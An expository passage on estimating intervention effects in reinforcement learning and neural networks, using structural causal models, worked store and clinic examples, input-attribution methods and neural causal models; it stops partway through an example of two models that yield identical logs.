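# Estimating intervention effects in reinforcement learning with structural and neural causal models

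## Background: reinforcement learning, causal models and interventions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Many questions about such a program are causal. For example, an engineer may want to know how a robot's next movement will affect the objects around it, or which of the robot's sensor readings drives the movement. To answer either question, the engineer needs to know what happens when someone intervenes to set one variable and leaves the rest of the system alone. Correlations between the variables are not in general enough to determine this. A structural causal model gives a rule for how each variable in a system is determined, so one can change the rule for a single variable and work out the consequences. If the rules are neural networks, the model is called a neural causal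 model.

Setting an input of a trained network is easy and always shows how the network's output changes, but the same change in the world may have a different effect. Much of the subject concerns when the two effects agree.

### Reinforcement learning in a small store

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by acting on its environment. At each step, the agent reads the environment's state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that its designer wants to be large. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent aims for a high return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. If the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process. Often the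 agent sees only part of the state, which is called its observation.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, work through an example small enough to compute by hand. Each morning a store is either full (S = 1) or empty (S = 0). The manager looks at the stock and either orders goods (X = 1) or does not (X = 0). By evening the store has either made a profit that day (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and the next morning it has a new stock level, S′. Here S is the state, X the action and Y the reward.

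A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Order whenever the store is empty" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes the stock level as input and outputs a probability of ordering. The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain state and following the policy from then on. An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. A transition model is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the agent can use it to simulate orders before placing any.

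An agent that learns online places the orders itself and observes the results. This can take a lot of trial and error. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that Q-learning provably reaches the optimal Q-function in the limit if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. An agent can instead learn from logged data, such as the manager's records. The manager's rule is then the behaviour policy, the policy that generated the data. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call learning "off-policy" when it uses data that other policies collected, and "offline" when the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Logged data raise a causal question because whatever led the manager to order may also have affected the next day's stock.

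### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) has four parts:

- noise variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- modelled variables, the ones of interest;
- one function for each modelled variable, which computes it from its direct causes among the other modelled variables and from its noise;
- a probability distribution over the noise.

All the randomness sits in the noise. Once the noise variables have their values, the functions determine everything else.

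In the store, each day has three independent noise variables. E is an operating error, D a burst of demand and M a swing in prices. E equals 1 on nine days in ten, while D and M each equal 1 on one day in ten. The functions are:

X = S ⊕ E

Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ E ⊕ M

S′ = (S ∨ X) ⊕ E ⊕ D

The sign ∨ means "or", and ⊕ yields 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1, so each noise variable equal to 1 flips the result. Without noise, the store would be full tomorrow if it is full today or the manager orders. An error or a burst of demand flips that outcome, and if both happen the flips cancel. Errors on nine days in ten are unrealistic and make the flipped outcome the usual one, but the numbers make the effects large enough to see. The key feature of the example is that E enters all three functions but is missing from the store's records.

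Every SCM induces a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and a two-headed dashed arrow between any two variables that share hidden causes. In the store's graph, arrows run from S to X, from S and X to Y, and from S and X to S′. Because of E, dashed arrows also join X with Y, X with S′, and Y with S′. D and M each enter only one function, so they add no arrows. The graph leaves out the functions themselves, so it can be the same whether ordering raises or lowers tomorrow's stock. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since a missing arrow rules out an influence that an arrow would only allow.

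A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even where neither affects the other. E and today's stock S are both confounders of the order and the next day's stock. S is harmless because the records contain it, so an analyst can compare only mornings with the same stock. The analyst can't do this for E because the records don't contain it.

### What do(X = x) changes

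The intervention do(X = x) forces X to take the value x. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) models this by replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. In the store example, do(X = 0) replaces X = S ⊕ E with X = 0. The functions for Y and S′ stay the same, as does the distribution of the noise. In the graph, the intervention removes every arrow into X, including the dashed ones.

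P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to equal x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if X were set to x in every case. The two can differ, which Deng and colleagues illustrate with scurvy at sea. There, P(y | x) describes the health of the sailors who happened to eat fruit, and P(y | do(x)) describes the health of a crew ordered to eat it.

If the store is empty one morning and the records show that the manager ordered nothing, then X = S ⊕ E implies that E was 0 that day. So S′ = (0 ∨ 0) ⊕ 0 ⊕ D = D, and the store is full the next morning with probability 0.1. If a new rule instead forbids ordering that morning, whatever the manager would have done, the absence of an order carries no information about E, which equals 1 with its usual probability of 0.9. The store is then full the next morning if exactly one of E and D equals 1, which has probability 0.9 ×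 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In symbols, P(S′ = 1 | S = 0, X = 0) = 0.1, while P(S′ = 1 | S = 0, do(X = 0)) = 0.82.

The same gap appears on a smaller scale when the manager orders on an empty morning. In the records, an order on such a morning implies E = 1, and the store is again full the next day with probability 0.1. Under do(X = 1), the probability is 0.18. Anyone who uses the records to decide whether to order will conclude that ordering makes no difference to an empty store, when forcing the decision one way or the other moves the probability between 0.18 and 0.82. A transition model that fits the records perfectly contains the same mistake, however much data it is fitted to.

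### Three kinds of question

A structural causal model (SCM) can be used to answer questions at three layers: what we observe, what happens if we set a variable to a given value, and what would have happened in a particular past case if a variable had been different.

| Layer | Question about the store | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | On empty mornings when the manager ordered nothing, how often was the store full the next day? | 0.1 |
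| Interventional | If a rule forbids ordering on an empty morning, how likely is the store to be full the next day? | 0.82 |
| Counterfactual | Yesterday the store was empty, the manager ordered nothing, and it is still empty today. Would it be full if the manager had ordered? | Yes, with certainty |

To answer the counterfactual, we first infer the noise from what happened. No order on an empty morning means that E was 0, and the store staying empty afterwards means that D was 0 too. Keeping both values and setting X to 1 gives S′ = (0 ∨ 1) ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1. On a new empty morning, the same action fills the store with a probability of only 0.18. The two answers differ because the counterfactual concerns one particular day, whose noise we can infer from the evidence. In most models the evidence only narrows down the noise, so the counterfactual answer is a probability.

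*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as usually about the future and counterfactual questions as usually about the past. Counterfactual questions are harder to answer from evidence, because an experimenter can forbid orders on a thousand future mornings but cannot rerun yesterday. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of patients who received a drug, where nobody can observe how those same patients would have fared without it.

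### The policy as a function in the model

The store's equations are a special case of a general form. One step of any Markov decision process consists of

X = f_π(S, U_X)

S′ = f(S, X, U_S)

with a similar function for the reward. The function f_π is the policy π, and its noise U_X allows for random choice. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) uses this pair of a policy equation and a transition equation. It may look restrictive to demand a deterministic function where textbooks have a transition probability, but Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, show that the rewriting is always possible. For a state with two values it is very simple. To make the store full with probability 0.82, draw U_S uniformly between 0 and 1 and let S′ be 1 whenever the draw falls below 0.82.

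When a decision process is written as a structural causal model, changing the policy is an intervention. In the formulation of Buesing and colleagues, running a policy μ instead of π means replacing the function f_π with f_μ and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The action can still depend on the state, so the literature calls this a soft intervention. Setting the action to a constant, as in do(X = x), is the extreme case, where the policy ignores the state.

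Under the store manager's rule, every term in Y except M cancels, so the store makes a profit on one day in ten. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Bareinboim and colleagues replace the manager with an agent that orders exactly when the store is full (X = S). Then Y = E ⊕ M, which equals 1 with probability 0.82, and the expected return rises to 8.2. No policy based only on the stock does better. The Q-function of this policy shows how much a single departure from it lowers the expected return. When the store is empty in the morning, ordering nothing is worth 0.82 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 8.2, and ordering is worth 0.18 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.56.

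According to *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), switching between policies that depend only on the state generally changes the distribution of the next state given the current state, but not its distribution given the current state and action. In the store example, an agent that orders nothing on an empty morning finds the store full the next day with probability 0.82, whichever such policy led it to order nothing. This result does not cover the manager's own rule, which depends on E, a variable the agent has no access to.

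The manager's rule therefore includes more than how often the manager orders at each stock level. Suppose an agent used its own random draws to order at the same frequencies, on 90% of empty mornings and 10% of full ones. Each day's stock and order entries would follow the same pattern as before. But the orders would no longer vary with E, and the equations then give a profit on 24.4% of days, compared with 10% for the manager. The agent does better than the manager here, but with other functions it could just as easily do worse.

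### Measuring the size of an effect

The average causal effect is the difference between the expected outcomes under two interventions, or under an intervention and a baseline such as leaving the system alone. When the store is empty in the morning, the probability that it is full the next day is 0.18 with ordering and 0.82 without, so the average causal effect of ordering is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64. When the store is full in the morning, the effect is zero because S ∨ X equals 1 either way. An average over all mornings falls between these figures and depends on how often the store is empty, so it may not show how the effect differs from state to state.

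Confounding can reverse the sign of an effect as well as hide it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, in which age affects both the physician's choice and the patient's recovery. Age is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. The physician gives treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. A patient recovers if younger than 0.4 under treatment 0, or younger than 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1. With Δ = 0.1, the records show that 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do, because everyone who gets treatment 0 is too old to recover under either treatment. If all patients received the same treatment, 40% would recover under treatment 0 and 30% under treatment 1. The average causal effect of treatment 1 relative to treatment 0 is therefore −0.1, while the difference in recorded recovery rates is +0.375.

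A difference in expected outcomes misses some changes entirely. An action that turned a sure profit of 10 into an even chance of 0 or 20 would have an average causal effect of zero on profit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares whole distributions and so registers the change. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

with the sum running over all outcomes y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows.

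Let P be the true distribution of tomorrow's stock after do(X = 0) on an empty morning (0.82 full, 0.18 empty), and let Q be the distribution predicted from the manager's records (0.1 full, 0.9 empty). Then D(P ‖ Q) = 0.82 ln(0.82 / 0.1) + 0.18 ln(0.18 / 0.9) ≈ 1.73 − 0.29 = 1.44, while D(Q ‖ P) ≈ 1.24. The divergence is therefore not a true distance, and anyone reporting it has to state the order of the distributions. From the value 1.44, one can tell that the records mislead, but not whether they make a full store look too likely or too unlikely. This limitation matters little when measuring an intervention's effect on a policy. Actions such as "left" and "right" have no average that could rise or fall, and the divergence between the policy's action probabilities before and after the intervention still measures how much they changed.

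## Treating a trained network as a causal model and setting one input

A trained neural network has the form of a structural causal model. Each unit computes a number from the outputs of earlier units, so the units are the modelled variables and their formulas are the functions. The input data supply the randomness. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) uses this construction to define the average causal effect of an input on an output, and several later methods adopt the definition. The definition is easy to apply, but the result depends on what happens to the other inputs when one changes, and the weights of an ordinary network contain no information about that.

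### From layers to structural equations

In a feedforward network, the units sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 1 − x₁)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x₂)

y = max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂)

When the inputs are 0 or 1, y equals 1 only if both inputs do, so the network multiplies x₁ by x₂. The three lines are already structural equations. In the causal graph, arrows run from x₁ to h₁, from x₂ to h₂, and from both hidden units to y.

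An SCM needs a distribution over its noise, which a network's weights alone don't provide. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore defines the model by the network and a distribution of inputs, and treats the inputs as the noise. Two analysts who run the same network on different data work with different SCMs and may find different average effects. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead model the inputs as variables that are themselves affected by noise, and a single noise variable may affect several inputs. An intervention such as do(x₁ = 1) can then replace the equation for x₁, just as do(X = 0) replaced the manager's rule in the store. Nothing inside the network is random because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output.

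An analyst who cares only about inputs and outputs can remove the hidden units by substitution:

y = max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₂))

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that a network with any number of layers can be reduced to a causal model with only its inputs and its output y. Starting at the output, they replace each unit with its formula and work backwards until only inputs remain. Setting an input changes y in the reduced model exactly as it does in the full one.

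Treating a trained network as an SCM does not imply that the network has learned how the world works. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as an SCM in the same way, but states that it is not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data.

### The average causal effect of an input

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect (ACE) of setting input xᵢ to the value α as

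ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The first term is the interventional expectation, the mean output when xᵢ is set to α in every case. One can estimate it directly by setting xᵢ to α in every row of a dataset, running the rows through the network and averaging the outputs.

The baseline is the mean of the interventional expectation as α ranges uniformly over the input's possible values. An input that never changes the mean output therefore has zero effect at every α. A fixed reference such as zero would be simpler, but it would make the results depend on where the input's scale starts. A subject expert can still choose a meaningful reference value.

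In the small network above, suppose x₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Setting x₁ to a value α from 0 to 1 gives a mean output of α/2. The baseline is then 0.25, so the ACE of x₁ = 1 is +0.25 and that of x₁ = 0 is −0.25. If the baseline is instead the mean output at x₁ = 0, the ACE of x₁ = 1 is 0.5. Published figures are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same baseline.

The measure averages over the other inputs, whereas a gradient depends on their particular values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard that dependence as a bias and illustrate it with the function y = ab and the reference point (2, 2). Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from the reference to the actual input, gives a = 3 a score of about 3.5 when b = 5 and about 51 when b = 100. Whether this is a flaw depends on the question, since raising a from 2 to 3 does add 100 to the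 output when b is 100. Averaging can also hide an effect. If a network outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, and x₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean output is 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1. The average effect of switching x₁ is therefore zero, although the switch flips the output every time.

Running the whole dataset through the network for every α is slow. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace it with a second-order Taylor approximation, where f is the function that the network computes:

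E[f(x) | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H C)

Here μ is the vector of input means with its i-th entry set to α. H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ, and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs with zeros in the row and column of xᵢ, which no longer varies. Tr sums the diagonal entries. The first-order term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The means and covariances come from the training data and need to be computed only once for all values of α.

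For networks with many inputs, H is slow to compute, so the method instead splits C into its principal directions and estimates the curvature along each from the network's output at μ and at a small step to either side. On a network for classifying handwritten digits, this cut the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. A polynomial fitted to the results at evenly spaced values of α gives the effect at any other value.

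The approximation is exact for a smooth product f = x₁x₂. With x₁ set to 1 and x₂ averaging 0.5, f(μ) is 0.5 and the correction is zero. The approximation can fail for a network with sharp corners. In the three-equation network, setting x₁ to 0.4 gives a true mean output of 0.2, but the formula returns 0 because the network is flat at zero around (0.4, 0.5). Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the formula for smooth units, but the network in their first experiment uses max(0, ·) units.

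### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. Its graph contains loops, and an SCM with loops may not define a unique distribution over its variables. Unfolding the network in time, with a separate copy of each unit for each step, removes the loops because every arrow then points forward.

The method for feedforward networks still works if the network never receives its own outputs as inputs. But many sequence models use each prediction as the next input, so setting an input at one step changes the inputs at later steps, and the means and covariances in the training data no longer apply. Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep each training sequence up to the chosen step, set the input to α there, and let the network generate what follows. They compute the means and covariances from these generated sequences. To limit computation,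 they look back only over a window of recent steps, whose length they estimate from the derivatives of the output with respect to earlier inputs.

When an agent simulates several steps ahead, its transition model also takes its own predictions as inputs. Overwriting a column of logged states would therefore miss every effect that passes through a later predicted state.

### The experiments of 2019

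The first test used a network trained on a standard dataset of iris flowers to identify one of three species from four measurements. Small petals had a positive effect on the output for *Iris setosa*, medium petals on the output for *versicolor*, and large petals on the output for *virginica*. A decision tree trained on the same data placed its petal-width thresholds in the matching regions.

A second experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues shows more clearly that the method measures how much a network's decisions depend on an input. They generated sequences of numbers in two classes, choosing the class of each sequence with a fair coin flip. The first three numbers were all close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around zero. A small recurrent network learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. The causal method gave the third number an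 effect of zero, whereas Integrated Gradients gave it a positive score. They then replaced one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. The zero was correct because the network's decisions did not depend on the third number, even though it carried as much information about the class as the first.

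When these sequences were generated, the coin determined both the numbers and the class. Changing the first number by hand would not change the class. The first number therefore affects the network's prediction of the class but not the class itself.

One of the other two experiments used a recurrent network trained on flight data. The method found that one plane's sideways acceleration after landing was strongly affected by its acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier. This is consistent with the official report on that flight, which described a slippery runway and late braking, but the comparison covers only one abnormal flight and one normal one. The last experiment used a network that draws handwritten digits from a set of control variables. The variable for each digit had a positive effect on the pixels that make up that digit, and two others controlled rotation and size.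 This experiment is better evidence that the method works, because the researchers knew by construction what the digit variables did.

### When one input causes another

The averages above assume that no input causes another. Inputs may be correlated, but only because hidden factors affect several of them at once. Setting xᵢ therefore leaves the distribution of all the other inputs unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for images, where someone can paint over one patch without changing its neighbours.

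The assumption can change the estimated effect. Suppose a network computes x₁ times x₂, and the two inputs are both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half.

- Among the cases in which x₁ = 1, x₂ is also 1, so the expected output is 1.
- If an analyst sets x₁ to 1 and leaves x₂ at its usual distribution, x₂ is 1 only half the time, and the expected output is 0.5.
- If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 makes x₂ equal to 1 as well, and the expected output is again 1.

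The network is the same throughout. The last two answers differ because of an assumption about where the inputs come from, which we cannot check by testing the network.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend 0.5 as the answer when the goal is to explain the algorithm. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the program. The true features may cause one another, but changing one entered number does not alter the rest. They illustrate the problem with ignoring this distinction using the same x₁ = x₂ data and a network that outputs x₁. If one averages the output over cases in which x₂ has a certain value, the average changes with x₂, because x₂ equals x₁ in the data. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing an output among the inputs, then give x₂ part of the credit if they are computed from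 these averages, even though the network's output does not depend on x₂.

This argument settles how to measure an input's effect inside the program. How the prediction changes when the feature itself changes is a different question. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) studies this question with a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education and both affect the job, so part of the effect of status passes through other inputs. Separating direct from indirect effects matters for fairness, since one might object to a direct effect of status on the prediction but accept an effect through education.

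Let x be the new value of the input, x* its baseline value, and Z the inputs that it directly causes. Write Z(x) for the values that those inputs take when the first input is x. Reddy and colleagues define three effects on the network's output ŷ:

Total effect = E[ŷ | do(x)] − E[ŷ | do(x*)]

Direct effect = E[ŷ | do(x, Z(x*))] − E[ŷ | do(x*, Z(x*))]

Indirect effect = E[ŷ | do(x*, Z(x))] − E[ŷ | do(x*, Z(x*))]

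The direct effect is the change in the output when the input changes and Z keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the input stays fixed and Z takes the value it would have had if the input had changed. In an ordinary feedforward network, the indirect effect is always zero because no connection joins one input to another.

Reddy and colleagues therefore add such connections, following a causal graph supplied by the user. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the new connections stay fixed while the rest of the network learns from the recorded inputs. In the second, the network computes each input that has causes in the graph from those causes, and training updates all the weights, with a penalty for differences between the computed and recorded inputs.

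The 2023 method requires the stronger assumption that no hidden confounders exist, whereas the 2019 method attributes all correlation between inputs to such confounders. When two inputs always agree, the data are not enough to determine which method is right.

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. That holds when the network adds up separate contributions from its inputs, but it fails when the output is the product x₁x₂. Suppose x₁ causes x₂, and moving x₁ from 0 to 1 also moves x₂ from 0 to 1. The total effect is 1, but the direct effect is zero because x₂ is held at 0, and the indirect effect is zero because x₁ is held at 0. Neither includes the change in output that occurs when both inputs move together.

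In experiments, the new method's estimates of total effects were usually closer to the true effects than the 2019 method's. Its average error was 0.06 on synthetic data, compared with 0.08 for the 2019 method, and 0.22 compared with 0.71 on signalling protein data. On a lung cancer dataset the errors were 0.54 and 0.78, but the new method's results varied by ±0.33. The comparison is not quite fair, because "true" here means the effect in the process that generated the data, while the 2019 method measures the effect on a network's output. The evidence is weaker for indirect effects alone. The new method did slightly better than a rival method based on Shapley values on one error measure (1.67 to 1.72) and slightly worse on another (2.86 to 2.80).

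Another approach leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a causal model of its inputs. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) do this for true-or-false inputs in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. They search for the smallest sets of inputs whose change would have altered a given prediction, letting the effects of each change spread through the causal model. In a case study of a US food assistance programme, ignoring the dependencies between inputs more than doubled the median number of causes reported, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious. The 14.9% figure depends on their assumption that the causal model of the inputs is correct.

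### Combinations that training never contained

The answer of 0.5 in the product example has a second weakness. When x₁ is set to 1 and x₂ keeps its usual distribution, half of the simulated cases are the pair (1, 0). The training data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the network's output at (1, 0) is extrapolation. Many different functions fit the training data perfectly and disagree there:

| Function the network learned | Output at (1, 0) | Mean output, x₁ set to 1 | Mean output, x₁ set to 0 | Effect of x₁ |
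|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ times x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All four networks have zero error on the training data, but the effect of x₁ on their outputs ranges from 0 to 1. The starting weights and the details of training determine which function a network learns. If x₁ causes x₂, this ambiguity disappears, because setting x₁ to 1 produces the pair (1, 1), which appears in the training data, and every network in the table has a total effect of 1.

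Strong correlation between inputs can distort estimates of their importance, even when the inputs aren't identical. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. They measured each input's importance by shuffling its values among the cases and recording how much the predictions worsened. When the inputs were independent, this method ranked them correctly for neural networks, random forests and linear regression. When two inputs were strongly correlated, the rankings for networks and forests placed those two above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The ranking for linear regression stayed correct. Shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates combinations far from any training example, about which the flexible models had learned nothing reliable. Hooker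 and Mentch compare this to testing a medical model on as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

More training data doesn't help if the same combinations of inputs are still missing. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a feedforward network trained on enough examples extrapolates a linear function correctly if the examples cover every direction around the origin. In its experiments, the errors were much larger when the examples covered only some directions. If x₁ = x₂ in every example, the data all lie on one line, and any weighted average of the two inputs fits them.

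### Effect on the output and effect in the environment

The effect on the network's output is how the output changes when someone sets one of its inputs, and the effect in the environment is how the world changes when someone sets the real variable which that input represents. An analyst who has the network and a rule for the other inputs can compute the first effect exactly by running the network. Any error comes from shortcuts such as sampling or the Taylor formula. The result correctly describes the network even when the network is extrapolating. For example, the product network does output 0 at (1, 0). The result gives the effect in the environment only if the network matches the world in the relevant respects.

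In a transition model fitted to the store manager's records, switching the action input from 0 to 1 for an empty store does not change the output at all, but forcing an order in the real store makes a full store the next day much less likely. Checking the network calculation more carefully would not reveal this difference, because the calculation is correct.

A trained model's response to a change in one input can differ from the real effect even without hidden confounders. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) simulates parental income P, school funding F and a graduate's starting salary S, with F = 2P³ and S = F − P², plus independent noise in each. With funding held fixed, higher parental income lowers the salary. But a random forest trained to predict S from P and F predicts a higher salary when parental income rises and funding stays fixed. It gets the direction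 of the direct effect wrong even though both causes of the salary are among its inputs.

A model can predict an outcome accurately using inputs that don't cause it. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of ice cream sales, which help predict drownings without causing them. They also prove that, under conditions that include no hidden variables, the inputs with a nonzero average effect on an accurate model's output are exactly the direct causes of the outcome.

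For a trained policy, the effect of setting an input is closer to the effect of changing what that input measures, because the network itself picks the agent's action. Setting a sensor reading in the policy's input shows exactly how the agent would act on that reading. But moving the object that the sensor detects may also change other readings, and the action's effects depend on the environment.

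### Setting units inside the network

An analyst can also keep the hidden units and intervene on them. In the three-equation network, do(h₂ = 0) stops x₂ from affecting the output, which then equals x₁ for inputs of 0 or 1. In larger networks, researchers set units to zero, replace a group of them with a simpler function, or give them the values they had on another input. *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) instead sets inputs to a baseline and follows the change through the hidden layers.

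McGrath and colleagues apply the idea to a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They treat the network's graph of computations as the causal graph, the prompt as the noise, and the internal activations and output scores as the modelled variables. They note that this reverses the usual difficulties of causal analysis, because the researcher knows the causal model with certainty and can repeat any intervention at will, but most of the variables have no obvious meaning.

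Total and direct effects can also differ inside a network. In one experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, with its output on another prompt. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the score of the most likely next word, while other layers that normally lower that score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the score that the word had lost. The total effect of replacing a layer's output was therefore much smaller than the direct effect on the score.

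## Neural causal models and the limits of learning from observation

An ordinary neural network computes an output from its inputs but does not model where those inputs come from. A neural causal model (NCM) gives every variable, inputs included, its own network. Xia and colleagues introduced the NCM and proved that for any causal model, some NCM gives the same answers to every causal question. They also proved that fitting an NCM to observations, however well, is not enough to find that NCM.

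### The parts of an NCM

An NCM is a structural causal model with two restrictions:

- Every noise variable is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Each one belongs to a set of modelled variables and is an input to the function of every variable in that set.
- Every function is a feedforward neural network, one per modelled variable. Its inputs are the variable's direct causes and the noise variables that belong to it.

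The noise variables are independent of one another, and training adjusts only the weights of the networks.

N_C denotes the noise variable that belongs to the set C. In the store example, the operating error E entered the functions for the order X, the profit Y and the next day's stock S′. An NCM can replace E with a single noise variable N_XYS′. E equals 1 on nine days in ten, so each of the three networks can recover E by checking whether N_XYS′ is at least 0.1. The price swing M affected only the profit, so N_Y can replace M, and N_S′ can replace the burst of demand D.

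An NCM represents hidden confounding through noise variables shared between modelled variables, such as N_XYS′. If each noise variable fed into only one modelled variable, the NCM would have no hidden confounders. Sharing noise allows confounding but does not require it, because a network's weights on a shared input can be zero.

Every NCM is an SCM, since it has all four parts of one, but the store's SCM is not an NCM because its noise variables take only the values 0 and 1. Xia and colleagues use uniform noise and feedforward networks for convenience, and show that their results also hold for any noise with a probability density and any class of functions that is flexible enough.

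To estimate a probability from an NCM, one draws values for the noise, computes each variable after its causes, and repeats this many times. For do(X = x), one sets X to x instead of computing it with its network. For a counterfactual, one keeps only the noise draws that reproduce what happened and reruns the model with those draws and X changed.

### Why an NCM can match any causal model

In their expressiveness theorem, Xia and colleagues prove that for every SCM there is an NCM that gives exactly the same answers at all three layers. The proof starts from the fact that once the noise is fixed, a variable's function is a rule that maps the values of its causes to its own value. If every variable has finitely many possible values, there are finitely many such rules, and the noise only selects one of them.

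Xia and colleagues illustrate this with diet and blood pressure. D is 1 for a diet high in vegetables, B is 1 for high blood pressure, and a hidden factor affects both. The true SCM has four noise variables with two values each, which makes 16 combinations. There are only four possible rules for B, because D is its only modelled cause: B is always 0, B equals D, B is the opposite of D, or B is always 1. Each of the 16 combinations determines a value of D and one of these rules. Grouping the combinations that have the same result leaves six cases:

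| Value of D | Rule for B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 | 16/256 |
| 0 | same as D | 18/256 |
| 0 | opposite of D | 30/256 |
| 0 | always 1 | 48/256 |
| 1 | same as D | 54/256 |
| 1 | opposite of D | 90/256 |

We can turn the table into an NCM by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into six pieces with these lengths. D and B share a single noise variable, and the piece it falls in determines the case. A unit that outputs 1 when its weighted input reaches a threshold can detect which side of a cut the noise is on. Networks of such units can compute any function whose inputs have finitely many values, so they can also apply the rule for B.

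The six cases are enough to answer questions at every layer:

- Among people with D = 1, the probability of high blood pressure is 54/(54 + 90) = 0.375.
- Under do(D = 1), B equals 1 for everyone whose rule is "same as D" or "always 1", which gives (18 + 48 + 54)/256 ≈ 0.469.
- People with a low-vegetable diet and high blood pressure have the rule "opposite of D" or "always 1". If they had eaten the other diet, 48/(30 + 48) ≈ 0.615 of them would still have had high blood pressure.

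The theorem establishes only that a matching NCM exists. The construction would be impractical for most systems, because a variable with five two-valued causes has more than four billion possible rules. It also requires the true SCM, which analysts do not normally have.

### Two models with the same records

Suppose a guide leads travellers to a fork where only one of two roads, 0 or 1, is right. The right road, U, is equally likely to be either. The guide sees a sign showing U and takes a road A that equals U with probability 0.9. The trip fails (Y = 1) exactly when A and U differ. A log records the road taken, A, and the outcome, Y, of every trip, but not U.

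One trip in ten fails on each road, so P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 0.1. Suppose a new rule sends every trip down road 1. A trip then fails whenever the right road is 0, so P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5. The failure rate rises because the rule doesn't use the guide's knowledge.

Another model produces the same log. The guide picks a road with a fair coin, both roads lead to the destination, and bad weather ruins one trip in ten whichever road the guide takes. Here P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.1. In both models, the four possible records have these probabilities:

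| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Both models are easy to write as NCMs. Let step(z) be 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The sign model is

A = step(N_AY − 0.5) ⊕ step(N_A − 0.9)

Y = A ⊕ step(N_AY − 0.5)

and the weather model is

A = step(N_A − 0.5)

Y = step(N_Y − 0.9)

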